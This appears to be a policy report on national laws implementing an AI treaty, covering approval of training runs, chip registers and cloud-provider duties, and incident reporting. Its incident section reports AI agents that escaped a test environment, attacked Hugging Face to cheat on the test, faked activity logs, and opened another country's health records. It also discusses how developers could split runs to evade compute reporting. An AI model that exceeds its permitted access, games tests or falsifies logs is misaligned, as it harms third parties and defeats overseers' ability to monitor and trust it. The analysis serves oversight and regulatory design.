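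Khan objects that OpenAI's rule of automatic permission would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. A developer would then have no evaluation to respond to and no findings to publish. Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. OpenAI's rule does protect companies from an office that never replies, and Khan accepts that there is value in preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's release.

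The legal effect of a missed deadline matters more when it differs between countries. Suppose two countries each give their authority 60 days to evaluate a model, and each authority can finish four evaluations in that time, but developers file six models in each country every 60 days. In the first country, a missed deadline counts as approval, so two models are released untested every 60 days, or about twelve a year. In the second, it counts as refusal, so about twelve models are waiting after a year, and the authority will need about six months to clear them before it can start on a new one.

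If half the developers in the second country respond by moving their filings to the first, the first country's authority receives nine models every 60 days, still tests four, and lets five through untested. The stricter authority has only three new models to evaluate, so it starts to clear its backlog and meets its deadlines more easily. But the number of untested models reaching the market in each period has risen from two to five, and the stricter country's citizens can use most of them over the internet. If the treaty also obliged countries to recognise each other's approvals, the stricter country would have to accept models that nobody had examined.

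Each default is also open to abuse. If silence means approval, a developer can file several versions at once, or send thousands of pages just before a holiday. If silence means refusal, a government can hold back a foreign competitor without giving a reason. Delay also costs money. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $288 million over 60 days, although the developer could use many of them for other work while it waited.

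American drug law treats the regulator's silence as consent to test a drug but not to sell it. A company can generally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objects. To sell the drug it needs express approval, and if the FDA misses its target date, the drug stays off the market. Early trials expose few people and the agency can halt them, whereas sales can expose millions. The same division would suit many AI models. Training could start unless the authority objected, because it can stop a run halfway and keep the unfinished model secure, while release would need express approval. If the training run itself could be dangerous, or the treaty is intended to halt progress, the developer should need written approval before training.

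For releases, a workable rule would give the authority 60 days from a complete filing and one 30-day extension, with written reasons. The authority would have to declare a filing incomplete within the first ten days or lose the right to do so. Khan's proposed extension only postpones the deadline, so the statute must still specify what happens if the authority misses it. The safer rule is that the model stays unreleased and the developer can ask a court to order a prompt decision. The court would rule only on the delay, and the authority would still assess the model.

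### Objections to approval

Belfield responds to complaints about delay by arguing that few companies can carry out frontier runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. They already plan for months and assess risks internally, so sharing that work with a regulator should add little delay. This was a reasonable estimate in 2024, but it depends on the number of filings staying small. Khan expects that number could grow as model versions and internal deployments multiply. Approval would then become slow unless the law exempted minor changes. The MIRI draft lets the treaty body approve a set of small modifications before a run starts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a new report after a "substantial modification", such as adding a feature or releasing a model's weights, if the change makes a new risk assessment necessary. Regulators would have 180 days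 to write detailed criteria.

Approval could also entrench large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over more revenue. Khan compares the requirements in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up reaches the frontier. The FRONTIER Act limits its independent assessments to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This helps newcomers, but a smaller company's model can be just as dangerous. A better law would apply the same safety test to everyone and have the state pay for a new developer's first evaluation. Large companies would still have an advantage because they help design the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the firms it evaluates. Khan recommends that CAISI publish those methods, have others validate them and keep the final say over the text.

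The objection that regulators cannot judge safety is the hardest to answer. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Khan adds that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. Nuclear regulators are better placed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, and engineers can estimate that risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but no comparable figures exist for a new AI model.

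A regulator that cannot prove a model safe can still check whether the developer ran the agreed tests, whether its security would prevent theft, and whether it left out unfavourable results. The regulator can refuse a filing that lacks evidence on any of these points. The law should present approval as a judgement on the evidence, and approval should not excuse the developer if the model later causes harm. The Convention on Nuclear Safety likewise leaves prime responsibility for safety with the licence holder.

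Many results will still be unclear, so the burden of proof will often decide the case. Belfield would place it on the developer, while the FRONTIER Act places it on a government that wants to suspend a model. The standard of proof also matters. Under the FRONTIER Act, independent assessors ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A government could apply that test honestly and still approve too many models, because its own economy would receive many of the benefits while other countries shared the risk.

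### What the treaty would have to fix

States could keep different legal forms, with one licensing companies and another approving each training run. The treaty would have to specify which runs need only notice and which need approval, and set a common waiting period and common requirements for what a filing must contain. It would also have to give every authority the power to halt a run, and define which changes to a model require a new decision. An inconclusive test should count against a developer seeking approval. A standard lower than proof of imminent catastrophe would be enough for an emergency suspension, provided the developer could get a hearing within days.

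The treaty's main text needs to require each party to prohibit anyone from releasing a covered model, or putting it into wide internal use, without written approval from the national authority. It also needs to state that a missed deadline never counts as approval. If these rules were left out of the main text, a national legislature under pressure from its own companies could reverse them with a one-line amendment. Article 7 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety shows how short such a provision can be.

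## Duties on data centres and cloud providers

Notification, approval and licensing all begin with a filing from the developer. A company that wants to hide a training run won't file, and the national authority then has no reason to look for the run. But a frontier run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and many developers rent the chips or the building that houses and powers them. The owner, called the compute operator, knows about the run whether or not the developer reports it.

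A cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long, and how much power and network capacity those chips use. It doesn't necessarily know what the chips are doing, because a customer who runs its own software on rented machines could be training a new model, serving an old one or simulating the weather. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such workloads are probably difficult to tell apart by power consumption if a well-resourced state is trying to disguise them. Some operators know even less because they run colocation sites, where the landlord supplies space and power and tenants bring their own chips. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in the Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), says such landlords may know little about who ultimately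 uses the computing power.

The authority can't reliably work out how many chips a data centre holds from its electricity use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 700 watts and its newer B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws that much in use. At the rated figures, 10 megawatts could supply about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 of the much faster B200s, before counting memory, networking and cooling. The authority therefore needs an inventory of chips that inspectors can check on site.

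### Which clusters to declare

The MIRI draft requires states to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, or are networked to work together. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are exactly at the limit and do not have to be declared, but adding a third would make them a covered cluster.

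Scher and colleagues chose this limit to fit their training thresholds. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. If 16 of them run at half that rate, they perform:

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 7.3 days, and the prohibited 10^24 in about two years. According to the draft, someone with undeclared chips could pass the lower threshold, but taking two years to reach the higher one would be impractical.

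However, Scher and colleagues limit further training of existing models to only 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in 73 days. A group with half a million dollars and a strong open-weight model could break that limit in under three months without owning any hardware it had to declare. They mention eight H100s as a possible lower threshold for declaration, which would double the time. But they expect clusters of fewer than 100 H100s to be quite difficult to find. They think intelligence services can probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100s, and are unsure about 1,000.

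A treaty with a higher training threshold could exempt many more clusters. If it restricted only runs above 10^26 FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach the threshold. Negotiators should therefore set the training threshold first and derive the cluster threshold from it, leaving a margin for faster chips and for several clusters working together.

### Five duties

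Each statute would have to impose the MIRI draft's duties on operators, with earlier deadlines than the state's own. If a state owes the treaty body a register within 120 days, its operators might get 60 days, which leaves the authority another 60 to check the entries and pursue missing ones. In the table, the register's contents and the deadlines for registers and transfers follow the draft. The other entries are one way to fill in what the draft leaves open.

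| Duty | Data | When | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the site and chips | Location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers, connections between chips | First register within 120 days, then an update every 90 days | National authority, which forwards it to the treaty body |
| Identify customers | Legal name, address, source of payment, owners, ultimate parent company | Before service starts, and after any change of ownership | Operator keeps the record and gives it to the authority on request |
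| Report large uses | Customer, sites, number of chips, hours used | On booking, then monthly | National authority |
| Record transfers | Serial numbers, sender, recipient, route, date | At least 14 days before the move | National authority and treaty body, which must approve |
| Refuse or stop service | Customer, chips affected, time of shutdown | As soon as the operator acts | National authority |

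When chips are housed in a colocation data centre, their owner should register the chips and the landlord should register the site, its power supply and its tenants. The authority can then compare the two filings. The MIRI draft also counts broken chips as working until the treaty body has certified their destruction. Otherwise an operator could report working chips as broken and keep using them.

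Resellers must identify their own customers and pass that information to the cloud company. Otherwise, a cloud company that rents 5,000 chips to a broker would know the broker's name but not who is using the chips. The reporting duty must also cover the operator's own use. Google, for example, trains models on its own chips, and a law that covered only rentals would exempt that training.

An operator can count a customer's chip-hours without examining the workload, which it would have to do to count FLOP. At the speed used above, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 281,000 chip-hours and 10^26 to about 28 million. A statute could set its reporting threshold in H100-hours and convert other chips by their rated speed. Some customers above it would only be running existing models, and they could explain this to the authority.

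Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter method called compute accounting. The data centre logs what its chips did, and inspectors verify the log, partly by re-running some of the work. They then check whether the unaccounted chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. If a site with 1,000 H100s can't account for 5 percent of its chip time, the gap is 36,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, or about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but eight such months would add up to enough for a forbidden run, so inspectors must carry the total forward from month to month.

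Transfer records would address a smuggling method that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has acknowledged. Tom's Hardware reports that companies rented space in Malaysian data centres, legally imported chips for them, and then shipped the chips abroad. But the MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice and approval for any planned transfer, except in safety and security emergencies. A data centre with 100,000 chips and a 5 percent annual failure rate would have to replace about 14 chips a day. The law should therefore let operators move spares between their own registered sites and report the moves afterwards.

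An order to stop service should name the customer, the chips and the deadline, and an operator that obeys it should not be liable for breach of contract. The operator should save the unfinished model securely, since it may be evidence and the customer may win an appeal. Without an order, an operator should have to refuse only customers who won't identify themselves or who lack a required licence. If it also had to judge whether a workload was dangerous, it would have to inspect its customers' code, and it would probably turn away many harmless customers.

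### The American record

The United States came close to adopting several of these duties. Under the executive order of October 2023, as Belfield described it in 2024, American companies had to notify the government of large data centres in the United States and of large foreign cloud computing jobs in any data centres they owned. The Commerce Department proposed more detailed rules in 2024. In January it proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used in cyberattacks. In September it proposed quarterly reports from companies that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or had a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that capacity has about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit.

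Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The customer checks kept part of their legal basis because they also relied on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, but the order that had called for the reports on training and clusters was no longer in force.

Since then, Washington has relied on export controls. Under these controls, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared able to rent them in data centres elsewhere, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let the Commerce Department license remote access, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports. The Senate did not pass it, and the department issued its own rule in November.

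The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts as 15,840 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. At the speed in the MIRI calculation, that many chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in 15 days and 10^25 in about five months. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

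Sellers must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That gives data centres a strong commercial reason to question their customers. Those that already serve the restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

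The rule is a useful precedent for a treaty, but its purpose is narrow. It restricts customers by nationality, so a French developer could rent 100,000 chips in Ireland for its own model without reaching the threshold. Regular reports cover only some exports. Suppliers can export without a licence to US-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil if they report each month, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Each report must name the parties and their parent companies and give the product, its performance, the quantity and the date. A chip register needs much the same data, plus serial numbers.

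The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, and that the department had supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The rule applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips. Other states would have more reason to rely on a statute that expressly gave the department this power.

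Congress may soon add a way to trace exported chips. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The March version, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would require a security mechanism for exported chips within a year of enactment, such as periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so an operator could move chips before the auditors arrived.

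### Operator duties elsewhere

The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year to a European database. That much power could run at most about 700 H100 chips at 700 watts each. The database could help an authority decide which sites to ask about chips, but it was designed for energy policy and doesn't record chip serial numbers or customers. It also exempts data centres used only for defence or civil protection, which a treaty register could hardly do. EU cybersecurity law also requires cloud and data-centre companies to register with national authorities and report significant security incidents.

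In China, data-centre and cloud companies need a telecommunications licence, and the Cybersecurity Law requires providers of many online services to verify users' real identities. These rules give the government considerable access to operators, but they do not produce a count of training computation that another state could check.

Malaysia plans something like a chip register. Data centre operators would disclose their location, power consumption, number of imported AI chips and large cloud customers, and the government expects to introduce a bill in 2027. According to The Jakarta Post, operators would have to declare only chips subject to US export controls. An operator could then carry out a forbidden training run on Chinese chips without declaring any of them. The MIRI draft avoids this gap by counting computing capacity regardless of who made the chips.

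Malaysia has controlled the export and transshipment of American AI chips since July 2025. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* quotes Johari telling Parliament on 1 December 2026: "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for a list of buyers. A treaty could make such disclosure automatic by requiring the exporting country to send the chips' serial numbers and the buyer's name before a shipment leaves.

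### One training run on several clouds

Suppose a treaty restricts training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and each country requires operators to report any customer that uses more than 10^25. A developer rents from twelve operators, two in each of six countries, and uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP at each. The total is 1.08 × 10^26, but no operator has to report the developer. If the countries lower the reporting threshold to 10^24, all twelve operators must report, but each country's authority receives only two reports, totalling 1.8 × 10^25. If the developer uses a different subsidiary for each contract, the reports also appear to concern twelve different customers.

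Training across distant sites is less efficient because the chips must keep exchanging model updates, but Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. Their example of a site that could contribute to a large run has 5,000 chips. Ten sites with 5,000 H100s each would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days if they lost no speed to slow connections. A quarterly report could arrive two months after the run had finished, so operators should report a large booking before the customer starts.

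Authorities could add up the reports only if the reports used the same identifiers. Every report should include a code for the customer's ultimate parent company, such as the Legal Entity Identifier that banks already use. When a developer notifies its own authority of a run, the authority could issue a run number that the developer would have to give every operator. The treaty body would add up the chip-hours under that number and compare them with the developer's estimate. A large booking without a run number would be questioned within days. Chip serial numbers would prevent double counting when a cloud provider and a reseller reported the same hours.

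The November rule in the United States counts capacity across "linked data centers" that operate as a single pool, so splitting capacity between buildings does not avoid the threshold. But a seller or operator may not know what its customer rents from a competitor, and only an authority with both sets of records can find out. A developer could still avoid detection by renting through shell companies with no visible common owner. The authorities would then need other signs, such as simultaneous bookings with heavy traffic between them. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal links but an external link only fast enough to send text to users, which would be too slow for sharing training updates.

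### Customer privacy and cost

A list of who rents how many chips would reveal companies' research plans, and perhaps a government's. Tan, the analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post, says that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that the authorities should set up a secure reporting channel. A statute would have to override those agreements so that operators could report to the authority, and it would have to penalise leaks of what they report.

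Belfield proposes a less intrusive system, in which auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised usage reports and could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run, but the auditor would not learn what it was computing. Fully anonymous reports can't be added up across countries, however. As a compromise, national authorities could hold the names and send the treaty body only coded identifiers and chip-hours. The codes would have to be the same in every country, and an authority would disclose a name only when the combined total passed the threshold or didn't match a declared run.

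The number of customers affected depends mostly on the reporting threshold. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a customer would spend about $560,000 to reach 10^24 FLOP, and few students or small companies spend that much. Reaching 10^22 FLOP would cost about $5,600, so a threshold at that level would cover many university projects. A register of serial numbers would probably cost operators little, since they already need an inventory for insurance and repairs. Moving small clusters into declared facilities, as the MIRI draft may require, would cost much more. A treaty that only restricts the largest runs could leave those clusters where they are.

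## Notifying authorities of serious AI incidents

An authority can learn from chip registers and customer records that a large training run is under way, but not that the model has since broken into someone else's servers. Often only the developer has the logs that would prove the break-in, so a statute must require the developer to report it. Two countries can both require "prompt reports of serious incidents" and still disagree about whether an event was serious, who should have reported it, when the deadline began to run, and whether anyone had to notify the country that was harmed.

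### Two incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. One was unreleased, and all had "reduced cyber refusals", according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Common Dreams. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the models had instructions to hack but not to leave the test. A swarm of AI agents (models acting on their own over many steps) got out of the test through a software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test.

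Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and then made this public. The local news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, 700 had joined the attack, and the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

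In the other incident, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

### The current rules

| Rule | Clock starts | Deadline | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Discovery of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional |
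| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risk | Optional |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, from January 2027 | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risk | Optional |
| EU AI Act, duty in force since August 2025 | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
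| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Every four weeks, with a final report within 60 days of resolution |

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarizes the California deadlines. The Code's deadlines apply only to companies that have signed it. OpenAI has signed it, but Meta declined and is bound only by the Act's vaguer wording.

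A drafting problem in New York's rule could let developers delay reporting. The New York State Senate's text allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" 72 hours from when it learns facts that give it good reason to believe so. If a developer has those facts on Monday but its lawyers don't formally determine that an incident has occurred until Friday, it could claim that it has until the following Monday instead of Thursday. The Illinois General Assembly avoided this by using only the reasonable-belief test.

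### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical terms. It is any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, where a catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
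- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

Under this definition, a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of the most capable model in the country, and the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt. This would be a serious omission in a treaty, because whoever holds the stolen weights can run and retrain the model outside every limit the parties have agreed. The EU Code treats theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and requires developers to report it within five days.

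The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and apparently did far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could be reportable under California's SB 53 only as deception. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

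The deception category was probably harder to judge than that answer suggests. The agents had faked log entries, and OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff. Whether this demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgement. The main independent report on the agents' behaviour came out only later in August, so the state had to judge the incident largely on what OpenAI had chosen to publish.

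New York's original act would have been more likely to cover the attack. The act required reports of events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. These events would have included some near misses. In March 2026, less than four months before the attack, the governor signed an amendment that replaced the definition with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

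OpenAI has also changed its position on which models the law should cover. Its June blueprint for a federal law called for reports of incidents "involving deployed models", which would have left out models still in testing. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

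The word "could" extends the proposal to near misses. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack, and it would also cover the Medicare incident if the agent got past a security control and the files were confidential. But it might miss an agent that takes over a computer without reading anything confidential. Mission Local reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May, and a hijacking can do damage even if no data leaks.

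A treaty could define incidents by what the model did, so that nobody has to estimate a catastrophe that didn't happen. Developers would report any case in which a covered model entered or altered a system outside its test environment without the owner's permission, as well as any theft of weights and any death or serious injury. Behaviour during tests would be exempt only while it stayed inside the test environment. Researchers could still provoke a model into deceiving them without filing a report each time, but they would have to report it if the model reached the internet without permission. Developers would log attempts that the safeguards stopped and send the log to the authority every quarter.

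The treaty's main text should define a reportable incident, because leaving the definition for later would be risky. Khan cites the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, as a warning. The Act requires reports within 72 hours but left the detailed definition of a reportable incident to a regulator, and that definition was still unsettled in June 2026. She expects that "critical safety incident" could cause the same dispute. The comparison is somewhat pessimistic, because the proposed cyber rules would have covered more than 300,000 organisations in many industries, whereas only a few companies train frontier models. But dozens of governments would have to agree on a treaty's definition, and any government that wanted to delay could keep arguing about it.

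### When each clock would have run out

The table applies the deadlines to both incidents, as if the New York and Illinois laws had already been in force. OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident sometime in August, so the table uses 31 August, the date most favourable to the company.

| Rule | Hugging Face: deadline | Does it qualify? | Medicare: latest deadline | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
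| California | 4 August | No, according to the state | 15 September | Probably not |
| New York and Illinois | 23 July | Arguably, as deception | 3 September | Probably not |
| EU Code | 25 July | Probably, if it covers internal tests | 5 September | Only if the breach was serious |

The EU entries are uncertain because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks. It lists death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Opening Australian patients' records would not normally breach EU law. The Code's request that signatories track incidents throughout a model's life has little legal force for an unreleased model if Huijts is right about the Act's exclusion of pre-market testing.

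If the Medicare incident had qualified, OpenAI's notice on 10 September would have missed the 72-hour and five-day deadlines whatever day in August the company learned of the incident. The notice would have met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the incident on or after 26 August.

In the Hugging Face case, a 72-hour reporting deadline counted from the end of the attack would have expired on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A company can't report what it doesn't know, so the deadline has to run from when it learns of the incident. But a company could then gain time by not looking. In the Medicare case, between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI learned what its agent had done, and a shorter deadline would not have reduced that part of the delay. The statute therefore also needs to require developers to monitor their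 agents and keep logs, and the deadline should run from when a developer that met this duty would have had reasonable grounds to suspect an incident.

The date of first suspicion will often be disputed. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, but it limited the outside investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. A mandatory report should state when staff first noticed anything unusual, even if they thought it harmless.

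### Who has to report

All three state laws require developers to report incidents and let members of the public report them too. In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew first. If Hugging Face had told an authority on 16 July, and the authority had asked every frontier developer to search its logs within 48 hours, OpenAI would have had to answer by 18 July. The statute should give the authority the power to require such searches, and organisations that already have to report cyberattacks should be able to tick a box if they suspect an AI agent.

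Reports from victims matter even more for open-weight models. Khan points out that a developer can't observe what happens to a model's weights after publishing them. Other companies run the model on their own machines, and only they or their victims will see an incident. A business that offers a covered open model to customers should have the same reporting duty as a developer, and a compute operator should have to report an agent it finds attacking others from its chips. Employees also need a way to report separately when their company stays silent.

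### Telling other countries

None of the American laws requires anyone to tell a foreign government about an incident. Illinois may forward reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government. California's list of recipients is much the same, according to the copy of the statute on CounselStack. New York may, at its discretion, send reports to "other governmental entities", which could perhaps include foreign ones. Even if the Medicare incident had been reportable in all three states, none of them would have been required to tell Australia.

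When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no announcement until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. States responded by writing the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which was ready by September and took effect in October. Under the Convention, a state must notify affected countries "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, when an accident has caused or may cause a release across borders that could be significant for another country's radiological safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and keep supplying information. The duty covers accidents at private facilities under the state's jurisdiction, and each state must name a contact point.

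The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to report accidents "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the state responsible for the accident decides whether it is significant enough to report. Neighbouring states can check that decision because their own instruments will detect radioactive fallout. An AI agent that quietly copies files may leave nothing that the victim notices, so an AI treaty would need to define more precisely which incidents states must report.

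The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, have one. Within 24 hours of assessing a disease outbreak or similar event, a state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the answer to any two of four questions is yes:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

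A few diseases, including smallpox, are always notifiable. The WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask a government to verify them. The government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. Even so, when the WHO asked China on 1 January 2020 about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, it did not receive information until 3 January.

A similar test would work for AI. A national authority would ask whether the model had entered or altered a system without permission, whether it had got past a safeguard or hidden its actions from its developer, whether the event affected people or systems in another country, and whether the same model was still running somewhere and could do it again. At least two yes answers would require notice to the treaty body and every affected state within 24 hours. The Hugging Face incident meets the test on the first two questions alone. The Medicare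 incident involved a system in another country, so it meets the test if the agent had no permission to open the files. If the developer's safeguards blocked an escape attempt, the authority would normally answer no to all four questions, and the attempt would stay in the quarterly log. Theft of a covered model's weights would always be notifiable, as smallpox is.

One incident may involve several countries. An American company's agent might run on chips in Ireland and attack a hospital in Australia. The authority that receives the first report should issue an incident number and send the notice, and the other authorities should add their information under that number, so that Australia doesn't mistake three reports of one attack for three attacks. The treaty body also needs the power to question governments, as the WHO can, because a government may want to protect its leading company. The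 United States and China agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents that could carry such notices, but it connects only those two countries.

### Objections to early notice

*False alarms.* A company that must report within 72 hours will sometimes report a model for something a human employee did. These mistakes are manageable while there are few developers. If ten companies each filed five reports a week, the authority would receive 2,600 a year, and at four hours per report it would need about six full-time staff to assess them. Mistakes are more serious once a notice goes abroad, because they could cause a diplomatic dispute. Notices sent abroad should therefore state how confident the authority is, and the authority should be able to withdraw them. Singer and colleagues want California to decide early how to sort incident reports by urgency, but they also think the state still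 has to ensure that the government receives enough information. Having too few reports seems to be the more pressing problem. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and it need not include any of the incidents described above.

*Self-incrimination.* A company that reports an incident gives prosecutors a lead. California's attorney general is investigating the attack that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, and another company might decide it is safer not to report. American companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, though an employee who signs the report may have one. EU law gives companies a narrow right to refuse to admit an infringement. The state forms come close to requiring an admission, because the developer must explain why the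 event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A better form would require only facts and leave their classification to the authority.

Aviation has a useful precedent for protecting those who report incidents. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them, and a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days generally avoids a penalty. An AI statute could similarly bar the authority from using a prompt and truthful report as evidence against the company that filed it. The authority should still be able to use evidence from other sources, and the protection should not apply if the company knew of the danger and carried on. Full immunity would be a mistake because a developer could take risks with other people's systems and escape the consequences by filing a report.

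*Duplicate filings.* From January 2027, a single incident could require reports to one office in California, one in New York, two in Illinois and the EU's AI Office, under three different deadlines, while the same engineers are trying to stop the attack. New York and Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law that they have designated, but Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in November that the federal proposals for incident reporting had yet to become law. Illinois also requires the federal law to include independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster, so one that covered only incidents might not qualify. Each implementing statute should instead accept the treaty's form, filed once with the developer's home authority, provided the other authorities receive a copy at the same time.

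### One form in three stages

The state forms have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. They have no fields for which model was involved, whom it affected, or whether it is still running. Since later reports are optional, a developer could send one paragraph after 72 hours and nothing more.

| Stage | Deadline | Contents |
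|---|---|---|
| First notice | 24 hours after reasonable suspicion if the danger continues or an outsider is affected, otherwise 72 hours | Model, dates, location of the chips, systems and countries affected, whether the model is still running, steps taken to stop it, a contact available day and night |
| Update | 15 days after the first notice, then every four weeks | Likely cause, date of the first warning signs, further victims, corrections |
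| Final report | 60 days after the incident is resolved | Established cause, relevant logs, changes to safeguards |

The first notice is short enough to complete without lawyers, and "unknown" should be an acceptable answer in any field. The developer would also have to notify the victim directly, unless the police asked it to wait. Later reports could contain details that would help an attacker, such as an unpatched software flaw, so the version sent abroad should leave those out until the software's owner has fixed the flaw.

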